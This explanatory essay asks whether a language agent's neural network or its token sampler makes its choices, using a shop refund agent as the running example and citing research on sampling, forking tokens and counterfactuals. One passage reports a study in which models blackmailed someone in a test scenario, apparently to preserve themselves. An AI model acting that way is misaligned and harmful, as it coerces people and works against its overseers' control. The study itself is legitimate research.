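# Whether the neural network or the token sampler makes a language agent's choices

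## How does a language agent get from a probability to an action?

A language agent is a program that carries out a language model's text as actions and feeds the results back to the model. The model produces its text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of a word. For each token, a trained neural network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Separate code, called the sampler, then picks one of those tokens, usually using a random number.

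When a token names a command, the agent may act on it by, for example, paying out money or deleting a file. If the sampler had drawn a different random number, the agent might have done something else. People commonly say that the agent chose the action, but it is less obvious which part of the program made that choice, or whether any part did.

Take an online shop with a customer-service agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived damaged and asks for the money back. The agent has looked up the order and now has to write the name of its next action: "refund" pays the customer, "ask" sends the customer a question, and "escalate" passes the case to a human employee. The network gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. (A real network would leave a little probability for thousands of other tokens, and a real model often splits a command's name into several tokens. Neither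 complication affects the example.)

### From context to probabilities

The network computes the next token's probabilities from the context, which is all the text it receives as input. For the refund agent, the context includes the shop's instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message, the order record and a list of available commands. It also includes every token already drawn for the current reply and any reasoning the model has written out.

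*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, explains the calculation. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers. Training has also given each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in a typical vocabulary its own list of the same length. To get a token's raw score, called a logit, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant for that token. Each token's list stays the same after training, but the context's list changes with every new word, so "refund" can score high after one complaint and low after another.

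The process has used no random numbers up to this point. Given the same context, trained weights and numerical conditions, the network computes the same scores every time. Hydari and Iqbal also reject the idea that a standard network tries out several lines of reasoning at random and keeps one. When a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, it generates that reasoning token by token, just as it generates the rest of the text.

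Raw scores can be negative, and they do not add up to one. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Lowering T sharpens the probabilities and raising it flattens them. If the raw scores in the refund example are 2.05 for "refund", 1.32 for "ask" and 0 for "escalate", the exponentials at T = 1 are about 7.77, 3.74 and 1. They add up to 12.51, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08.

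A shortcut for other temperatures is to raise each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 means squaring them, which gives 0.384, 0.090 and 0.006, or about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 after rescaling. A temperature of 2 means taking square roots, which gives about 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17 after rescaling. "Refund" remains the most likely at every temperature, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises.

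Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. A top-k cut keeps the k most probable tokens. A top-p cut keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, a top-k cut of 2 and a top-p cut of 0.9 both remove "escalate" from the refund agent's options, and rescaling raises "refund" to 0.67 and "ask" to 0.33. The agent then cannot escalate at this step, although the network gave that action a probability of 0.08.

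Developers can apply these operations in sequence, and Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* points out that the order affects the final probabilities. In the refund example, if a top-p cut of 0.6 comes before a temperature of 2, only "refund" remains, because its probability of 0.62 already reaches the threshold. If the cut comes after the temperature, "refund" remains with a probability of 0.59 and "ask" with 0.41.

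### From probabilities to an action

The sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains u. At temperature 1, "refund" covers 0 to 0.62, "ask" covers 0.62 to 0.92, and "escalate" covers 0.92 to 1. The table shows the results for two values of u at three temperatures.

| Temperature | "refund" | "ask" | "escalate" | u = 0.71 | u = 0.85 |
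|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1 | refund | ask |
| 1 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 1 | ask | ask |
| 2 | 0 to 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 1 | ask | escalate |

The network's raw scores are the same in all six cases, yet all three actions occur. The random number doesn't determine the action alone either, since 0.71 leads to a refund at one temperature and to a question at the other two. The order of the stretches also affects the result. If the code put "escalate" first, "ask" second and "refund" last, 0.71 would select "refund" at temperature 1, even though the probability of each action would be unchanged.

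Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token, so the refund agent always refunds. Programs that accept a temperature of zero usually decode greedily or nearly so at that setting, because the formula would require dividing by zero. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token even when its lead is small. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025), a note on language models that simulate coin tosses, considers a model that gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. The model behaves much like a fair coin with random draws but would answer "Heads" every time with greedy decoding.

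Once the sampler has picked a token, the program appends it to the context and the network computes new probabilities for the next one. After "refund", the likely next tokens spell out an order number and an amount, whereas after "ask" they begin a question to the customer. The program builds a reply one token at a time and never compares whole replies. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens.

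When the reply is complete, the agent's surrounding code interprets it as a command and carries it out. The code then adds the result, such as a payment confirmation, to the context for the next round, so the agent runs a loop over tokens inside a loop over actions. Many draws change only the wording of a sentence, but at a fork, a point in the text where two or more likely tokens lead to different actions, a single draw can change the rest of the run.

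### Seeds and repeatable runs

The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Its starting value, the seed, determines every number that follows. If a seed produces u = 0.71 when the refund agent names its action, rerunning the agent with the same seed will produce 0.71 at that point, and at temperature 1 the agent will ask its question again.

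Hydari and Iqbal show why this holds for a whole run. If two copies of a model have identical weights, code, settings and context, and their generators are in the same state, then under controlled numerical conditions both networks compute the same probabilities. Both generators supply the same u, so both samplers pick the same token. The contexts are then still identical and the generators have advanced by the same amount, so the same is true of every later token. The tutorial includes a script that tests this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, an early, small OpenAI model. It draws 40 tokens from each at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-k cut of 50, and checks that the two sequences match.

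The same step can therefore be correctly described as random or deterministic. The reply is a sample from a set of probabilities until the random number generator's state is fixed, after which it can be computed from that state and the network's probabilities. Simmons uses the second description to define the sampling function, which takes the probabilities and a number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The function is deterministic because the random number is supplied from outside.

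A rerun, by contrast, repeats the same context on the same model with fresh random numbers. At temperature 1, about 62 out of 100 reruns will produce "refund". Hosted models use fresh numbers by default, and users who ask for the same numbers may still not get an exact repeat. Google Cloud offers a seed setting but promises only a "best effort" to return the same response. Some variation can remain even at temperature zero because of how servers carry out the arithmetic.

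### Where else two runs can part

The draw is one of six layers at which Hydari and Iqbal locate variation in agents. Applied to the online shop, their list looks like this:

| Layer | How two runs might differ | What would make them match |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | One draw lands on "refund", the other on "ask" | The same seed, with the same model, context and settings |
| Model computation and serving | The probabilities come out slightly different | Control of hardware and software, which customers of a hosted service usually lack |
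| Context | The agent retrieves another version of the refund policy | A stored copy of the context |
| Parsing and control code | A malformed command triggers a retry, or a timeout ends the run | The same code, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | The order database shows a new delivery status | Recorded tool results |
| Business process | Earlier differences add up to a refund for one customer and a wait for another | No single setting; the shop has to trace and measure whole runs |

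If the shop's manager sees the agent refund one customer and question another who sent the same message, the sampler may not have caused the difference. The manager could attribute the difference to random sampling only after checking in the logs that the context and the probabilities were the same in both runs.

### Who sets the temperature

Traditionally, the agent's developer sets the temperature in a field of the request to the model's provider. A sample request for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and a seed of 5. By late 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken this control away from users of their leading models, and Google had begun to do the same.

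According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out temperature, top-p and the fields that report token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A shop that ran its refund agent on GPT-6 Astra could therefore neither look up the 0.62 nor adjust it.

Anthropic has also restricted these sampling settings. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* directs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and offers an "effort" setting that controls how deeply the model thinks. On Claude Opus 5, Anthropic returns an error for any value other than the default. According to the reference documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0, the value at which the softmax formula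 leaves the network's own probabilities unchanged. Some older models still accept other temperatures. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention such requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as late as November.

The Ruby documentation also describes temperature as the "amount of randomness injected into the response", which is loosely worded. Temperature changes how the line from 0 to 1 is divided among the tokens, but the sampler uses one random number per token whether the temperature is 0.5 or 2.

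Google is making the change in stages. Schmalbach, a software developer, reported in a July 2026 blog post on Google's migration guide that two models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept requests containing the old settings but ignore them. A developer who had set the refund agent to a low temperature could lose that setting without warning. EvoLink, quoting Google's guide, reports that future model generations will reject such requests with an error.

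People who run an open model on their own hardware can still choose all the sampling settings, as the GPT-2 script does. Either way, a developer or provider sets the temperature. In the standard procedure, the network doesn't receive T or u as input, and it receives the result of a draw only afterwards, as another token in the context.

### Four candidate answers

Technical vocabulary does not settle who or what chose the refund. Simmons counts the sampling function as part of the language model by definition, and Mistral AI writes of the model both assigning the probabilities and picking from them. Hydari and Iqbal keep the two apart, and consider it imprecise to call a model inherently random when the same model can run with greedy decoding. Four answers are open:

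- The network makes the choice, because it turned the customer's complaint into odds of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, and the sampler only carries those odds out.
- The sampler makes the choice, because three actions were possible before the draw and one remained after it.
- The network and the sampler make the choice together, because an action comes about only when both have done their part, and the agent is the system that contains them.
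- Nobody makes the choice, because a calculation followed by a random number produces an action without anyone choosing it.

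## How much of an agent's behaviour does the random draw settle?

One way to compare the network's claim to the choice with the sampler's is to measure how much each contributes to the result. Entropy, which states in bits how much a set of probabilities leaves open, offers such a measure:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In the refund example, "refund" adds 0.43 bits to the sum, "ask" adds 0.52 and "escalate" adds 0.29, for a total of 1.24 bits.

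### Counting the bits

If all the tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 were equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. In the refund example, the network reduces this to 1.24 bits, and the draw removes the rest. By this measure, the network removes about 15.4 bits, or more than 90% of the uncertainty, which seems a good reason to attribute the choice to the network.

However, most of those 15.4 bits came from ruling out tokens that were never plausible for a refund agent, such as "banana". The customer cares whether the agent refunds, asks or escalates, and that choice accounts for the last 1.24 bits. If the count starts from these three commands instead of the whole vocabulary, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The network removes 0.34 bits and the draw removes 1.24, so the network's share falls to 22%. The right starting point depends on which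 alternatives the explanation has to rule out, and this can't be determined from entropy.

The shares also depend on settings outside the network, so a developer can increase the network's share without changing the network. The refund agent's random draw supplies 1.47 bits at a temperature of 2, 0.79 bits at 0.5, and none with greedy decoding.

Training changes how much the draw settles. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and measured the probabilities of the first token. Before its final stages of training, the open model OLMo3-7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. The draw therefore settled 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten options. The version trained further for reasoning gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.4%, which left only 1.46 bits for the draw.

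The number of bits a draw settles doesn't measure its consequences. If the agent is equally likely to open its message with "Hi" or "Hello", the draw settles a full bit, but the customer gets the same treatment either way. A draw with a 2% chance of deleting the customer's account settles only 0.14 bits on average. To find out how much an agent's behaviour depends on a draw, researchers have to change the drawn token and see what happens next.

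### When an earlier draw settles the action

Suppose the refund agent writes a phrase of reasoning before it names its action. It writes "The policy covers this" with probability 0.55 and "The damage is unproven" with probability 0.45. (For simplicity, treat each phrase as a single draw.) The chance of a refund is 0.98 after the first phrase and 0.05 after the second, so the overall chance is 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.56.

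Reruns from before the phrase would end in a refund only 56 times in 100. In a run that does end in a refund, the probability of "refund" just before the action will usually have been 0.98. That number alone overstates how far the network fixed the outcome, because it is measured after the phrase has been drawn. The uncertainty about whether the customer gets a refund falls from 0.99 bits before the phrase to an average of 0.21 bits after it, so the earlier draw removes nearly four fifths of the uncertainty on average.

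Gu and colleagues switched off their models' written reasoning before measuring the digits to avoid this mistake. A model that reasons first may already have written a digit in its reasoning, and the probabilities at the answer would then mostly reflect that earlier draw.

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's runs up to a fixed point and resampled the rest many times. The situation at that point accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes when the model wrote no reasoning and 62% when it did. Written reasoning adds more token draws between the situation and the action, and each draw is another chance for two runs to diverge.

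### Which tokens are forks?

Most random draws settle very little. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on problems from a mathematics competition. At a temperature of 1, about half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about 0.97 bits if the paper uses natural logarithms, or roughly the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

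The high-entropy tokens were often words that turn or extend an argument, such as "however", "wait", "suppose" and "because". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had low entropy. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at the high-entropy tokens, the model's scores fell considerably more than when they lowered it only at the others. They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. It scored 11.04 percentage points higher on the 2025 problems than the same model trained on every token.

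Wang and colleagues call these high-entropy tokens forks, but a different draw at one of them might not have changed the answer. "Because" and "since" may both be likely at the same point and lead to the same conclusion. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues tested whether different draws changed the answer, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They went through one reply to each question token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted it for the original, generated 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per reply, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

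They looked for points in the original reply where the likely final answer changed abruptly. They also estimated the chance that a run would finish without drawing an alternative token that greatly changed the likely outcome.

| Task | Replies with an abrupt change | Estimated chance of avoiding every such alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
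| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Short stories with two possible endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |

The coin task has no abrupt changes, yet the estimated chance of avoiding an outcome-changing alternative is only 0.20. The two columns can differ because a reply may reach its answer without an abrupt change and still pass many points where an unlikely draw would have led to a different outcome. Each such draw is improbable, but the chances add up over the whole reply.

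One HotpotQA question closely resembles the refund agent's two-step case. GPT-3.5 first had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the model wrote "Mia" in its first step of reasoning. After that, almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues point out that an estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

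Some forks look trivial. In one mathematics problem, the leading answer depended on whether GPT-3.5 opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar examples from a small Llama model with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. At the fork, the model normally ranked a comma, a full stop or the word "The" first, and the solution that followed left out a number it needed. When the experimenters reduced the model's bias towards common tokens, a word it had ranked second or third moved into first place and the solution was correct. A fork exists because the network responds very differently to two similar texts, and random sampling is only one way a run can end up on a particular branch.

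Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. Someone who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the rest of the story to fit, but a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, while the content of a model's output may be determined only as the model generates it.

### Redrawing whole sentences

GPT-3.5 wrote short replies by current standards. A model that reasons at length has more chances to correct an unlucky token, so later researchers redrew whole sentences instead.

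Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used ten difficult mathematics problems that a small reasoning model from DeepSeek solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences in length. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They compared the final answers, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer most. Sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation had less effect, since the calculation often followed from a plan already in the text.

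In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write a certain five-digit base-16 number. It was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and most continuations from there reached 19. Bogdan and colleagues found that forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal this turning point, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

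When a sentence is redrawn, its content may also return in other words a few lines later, in which case the original draw settled little. The follow-up study, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), therefore counted how many redraws it took to stop a sentence's content from returning. The researchers used a test scenario in which four models blackmailed someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four redraws, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model went on to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail took more redraws to remove, but removing them had a larger effect.

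This count helps separate the network's contribution from the random draw's. If an idea keeps appearing however many times the sampler redraws, the context and the network's training explain it better than any single random number does. If the idea disappears after one redraw, it appeared in the original run partly by chance.

Macar and colleagues also studied a decision much like the refund. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite a job applicant to an interview, and ran each prompt 100 times. In the eight prompts they selected because the answers varied, the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average. The same applicant could get an interview in one run and a rejection in the next. Certain sentences in the model's reasoning consistently shifted the odds. For instance, a rejection became more likely once the model had described an applicant as overqualified.

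### What is in place before the draw?

Other experiments suggest that a model can be largely committed to an action before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would call a tool such as a search function. The probe was highly accurate even just before the first token of reasoning, and its predictions at that point matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The researchers also shifted the network's activity along the direction that distinguished calling a tool from not calling one. This reversed the model's decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

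These results support the view that the network settles decisions that the question makes easy, but they tell us less about close calls. The probe distinguishes between different questions, some of which plainly need a tool and some of which don't. It couldn't predict which of two reruns of the same question would call the tool, because the network's activity before the first draw is the same in both. For the refund agent, a probe might detect a leaning towards "refund", but it would detect the same leaning in the runs that end in "ask".

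*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) notes that a tool call in Qwen3 opens with a special marker, which is the first token generated exactly when the model decides to call a tool. If the marker and an ordinary word have similar probabilities, the draw of that first token determines whether the agent acts or merely replies.

In a harder task, the preference developed much later. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed an open OpenAI model in a small maze with a key and a locked door. At many points in its reasoning, they made it pick one of four directions and recorded the probability of each. The direction it eventually took averaged a probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and 0.92 during the last quarter. The preferred direction changed six times on average before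 it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated its decision in words, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

Each of those changes followed text that the sampler had helped to produce. But a forced choice measures what the model would do if it had to act at once, and that kind of measurement missed sentence 13 in the base-16 problem. Okcu and colleagues' figures show how a preference forms, but not how much different draws would have changed it.

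In rhyming verse, the network can prepare for a specific word. In 2025, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The network also used these patterns to build the line, which led up to "rabbit" with a comparison. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted the pattern for a different word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

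Later work has found similar preparation in other models, though the evidence is uneven. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning mechanisms that parallel those in Haiku and reports changing the rhyme in advance in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from all three families of open models they tested, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it to produce the rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, in which the same internal pattern must cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

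A network can prepare a word several tokens before the sampler draws it, so Bigelow and colleagues' picture of models that decide everything as they go is too simple. In the couplet, however, the network prepared both "rabbit" and "habit". The line ended in "rabbit" under greedy decoding, but with random draws, preparing two candidates would narrow the possible endings without selecting one.

### Thinking of a number

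People can make a choice and keep it to themselves. If a language model could do the same, its choice might exist before any random draw revealed it. One test is the game of 20 questions, in which one player secretly thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot answering in a game of twenty questions never settles on an object. Each answer rules some objects out, and when the player gives up, the model generates an object that fits the answers so far. If the player regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

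Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, turns this into a proof for a simple version of the game. A user tells the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The model runs at temperature zero until the user asks for the number, and only the answer uses random draws, so every run has the same text and internal state up to the question. If one run answers 3 and another answers 7, neither run can have secretly chosen its number before the question, because the two runs were identical until then.

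Shkolnikov tested two open models on a version with ten numbered options, and their answers were spread across all ten unless the context already stated the secret choice. When it did, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They also kept to a choice the sampler had made, once it was in the context, in about 99% of continuations.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that had been asked to pick a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, each model was asked whether its number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10, with 200 runs per question. If a model had picked one number before the question came, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions would have to add up to 1. Seven models answered "no" every time, for a total of 0, and most of the others had totals well away from 1.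 One version of GPT-4o came close with 1.085, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, so the near match was probably a coincidence.

That version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in about 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 and about 90% at 0.1. It had a strong leaning, like the refund agent's leaning towards a refund. With greedy decoding, such a leaning arguably amounts to a choice, because the context then fixes the model's output. Shkolnikov replies that the question is part of the context, so a deterministic answer still reflects the network's state after it has processed the question, and a different question might have produced a different number.

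The same reasoning applies to mid-game checks. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a special phrase to interrupt a game of 20 questions and probe the model. If the model names a different word each time, it may have had no earlier choice to report, rather than having changed its mind. In Shkolnikov's experiments, answers drifted in this way when the context contained no choice, and the drift almost disappeared when it did.

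Telling the online shop's refund agent to decide silently and then reply "ready" would therefore not make it decide any earlier. Two runs that reply "ready" with identical contexts are still in the same state, even if one later refunds the customer and the other asks a question. If the shop wants the decision made at that point, the agent has to write it down.

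## What explains why the agent did one thing rather than another?

Suppose the refund agent runs at temperature 1, the random number is 0.71, and the agent asks the customer a question. The shop's manager wants to know why. Part of the answer is that the customer attached no receipt and the network gave "ask" a probability of 0.30. But the manager may also want to know why the agent asked rather than refunded. The missing receipt doesn't settle that, because the receipt is also missing in the 62 out of 100 reruns that end in a refund.

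List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows earlier work on explanation and holds that good answers to why-questions are typically contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. For example, people ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction rather than stopping. List thinks that describing an AI system as an agent with goals and options gives explanations this form. But the form alone doesn't explain the refund agent's choice, because the same network state leads to a question in some runs and a refund in others.

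### The difference-making test

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), defended the idea that mental states cause actions. Their opponents argued that the brain's physical states already do all the causal work. List and Menzies replied with an account on which a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. List, who builds the account into a wider theory of free will, states the test as two conditions:

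- If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
- If the person had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would perform the action.

When an intention to vote "yes" leads someone to raise an arm at a meeting, the intention explains why they raised it rather than keeping it down. They would not have raised it without the intention, and they would still have raised it if they had the intention and the room were a little warmer.

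For the refund agent, the network's scores can stand in for the mental state, though List has higher-level states such as goals in mind. Reruns with fresh random numbers can serve as the similar circumstances. In the version where the agent first writes "The policy covers this", "refund" then has a probability of 0.98. The probability would have been 0.05 if the network had been in the state that follows "The damage is unproven". The network's state passes both parts of the test if the test allows up to 5 exceptions in 100.

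If "refund" and "ask" each have a probability of 0.5, the network's state doesn't explain why the agent did one rather than the other, because half the reruns from the same state end in the other action. The same problem arises in the original case, where "refund" has a probability of 0.62 and "ask" has 0.30. The state doesn't explain why the agent asks, and it doesn't clearly explain why the agent refunds either, because 38 reruns in 100 do something else. It does explain the broader fact that the agent answered the complaint with one of three sensible commands.

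The random number doesn't pass on its own either. If it had been 0.72 instead of 0.71, the agent would still have asked, so the exact value made no difference. The agent asked because the number fell between 0.62 and 0.92. But those limits come from the network's probabilities, and for another customer a number in the same range might produce a refund. The fact that passes the test is that the number landed in the range the network's probabilities had given to "ask", which involves both parts of the program.

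### Can anyone explain a chance outcome contrastively?

In his 1986 essay "Causal Explanation", the philosopher David Lewis accepted that people can explain a chance event by describing its causes, but denied that they can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. Everything they could cite from before the event would have been the same if the other outcome had occurred.

Peter Lipton's 1990 essay "Contrastive Explanation" suggests why some contrasts are easier to explain than others. Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. If the agent questioned one customer and refunded another who had attached a receipt, the receipt is such a cause. The context contains no such cause if the two customers sent identical messages.

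Christopher Hitchcock defended contrastive explanations of chance outcomes in "Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism" (1999). On this approach, we assume that one of the two outcomes occurred and look for factors that shifted the probability between them. Suppose a receipt would have changed the refund agent's probabilities to 0.80 for "refund", 0.12 for "ask" and 0.08 for "escalate". Among runs that end in either a refund or a question, the agent asks in 33% without a receipt and 13% with one. The missing receipt is then part of why the agent asked rather than refunded.

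Lewis could reply that the receipt was also missing when the agent gave a refund. Hitchcock wants an explanation to cite a factor that made asking more likely relative to refunding, while Lewis wants a factor that determined which one the agent did. Hitchcock's answer is useful to a manager who is rewriting the shop's instructions, but less useful to a customer who wants to know why she had to answer a question when someone with the same complaint got a refund.

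Strictly speaking, Lewis's denial applies only to genuine chance, and the refund agent's random number comes from a deterministic procedure. A manager with complete logs could therefore give the customer a true contrastive explanation by telling her that the number was 0.71, but this would hardly satisfy her.

### Reversing the list

The number 0.71 selects "ask" only because of the order in which the code lists the tokens. If the list is reversed, the same number selects "refund", even though the message, policy, network and odds are unchanged.

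A reason for asking, such as the missing receipt, raises the probability of the "ask" token and so widens its stretch of the line, whatever order the code lists the tokens in. The draw does not respond to such reasons. It completes the causal explanation of why the agent asked rather than refunded, but it adds no consideration in favour of asking.

### What if the customer had attached a receipt?

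The manager might also ask what the agent would have done if the customer had attached a receipt. One way to answer is to add a receipt and run the agent again, which gives a refund with probability 0.80. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, distinguish this kind of intervention from a true counterfactual, which is about the particular run that took place. In their view, a counterfactual must keep whatever was specific to that run, including its randomness.

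With the original list and the number held at 0.71, the agent would have refunded, since "refund" now covers 0 to 0.80. But this method depends on the arbitrary order of the list, so it can give strange results. Suppose the number was 0.91, which also selects "ask", and the customer had written a vaguer message that changed the probabilities to 0.50 for "refund", 0.40 for "ask" and 0.10 for "escalate". The probability of "ask" would have risen by a third, more than that of any other action, and the probability of "escalate" by only a quarter. Yet the agent would have escalated instead of asking, because "ask" would now end at 0.90.

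The Gumbel-max method avoids this. Instead of one random number for the whole list, the sampler draws a separate one for each token. These numbers, called Gumbel noise, have a probability of exp(−exp(−x)) of falling below any value x, and a program can make one from an ordinary random number u as −ln(−ln u). The sampler adds each token's noise gᵢ to the logarithm of its probability and picks the token with the largest total:

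sᵢ = ln pᵢ + gᵢ

This procedure picks each token with exactly the right probability. The chance that token j's total stays below x is exp(−pⱼ exp(−x)). For token i to win with a total of x, its own total must be x, which has a density of pᵢ exp(−x) exp(−pᵢ exp(−x)), and every other total must be lower. The noises are independent, so these terms multiply. Since the probabilities add up to one, the product is:

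pᵢ exp(−x) exp(−exp(−x))

Adding this up over every possible x gives token i's chance of winning. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the sum into pᵢ times the integral of exp(−t) from 0 to infinity. That integral is 1, so token i wins with probability pᵢ.

Here is one set of noise values for the refund agent, first without and then with a receipt:

| | "refund" | "ask" | "escalate" |
|---|---|---|---|
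| Log-probability, no receipt | −0.48 | −1.20 | −2.53 |
| Noise | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Total, no receipt | −0.68 | **−0.30** | −2.13 |
| Log-probability, receipt | −0.22 | −2.12 | −2.53 |
| Total, receipt, same noise | **−0.42** | −1.22 | −2.13 |

The agent asked, but it would have given a refund if there had been a receipt. If the noise for "ask" had been 2.50, it would have asked with or without a receipt. The method no longer depends on the order of the list, but the noise is still not a reason for any choice. Swapping the noise values for "refund" and "ask" would have produced a refund without a receipt.

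### Holding the noise fixed

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this sampler into two small open models. They chose it for its counterfactual stability, which means that, with the same noise, another token can replace the one drawn only if its probability has risen relative to the drawn token's. If "A" is drawn when its probability is 0.6 and "B" has 0.4, then "A" must be drawn again with the same noise when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Top-k and top-p cuts can break this guarantee.

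Chatzi and colleagues stored the random number generator's state at every token. Reusing only the seed would not have been enough, because an edited text can have a different number of tokens, which would match the random numbers to the wrong positions. In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it followed the original almost as far as the island, where Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Since the random numbers were the same, the different ending came from the name's effect on the network's probabilities.

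They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions. The continuations stayed closer to the originals when the sampler reused the old noise than when it used fresh noise. The effect was also present, but smaller, with a sampler that uses one number and an ordered list.

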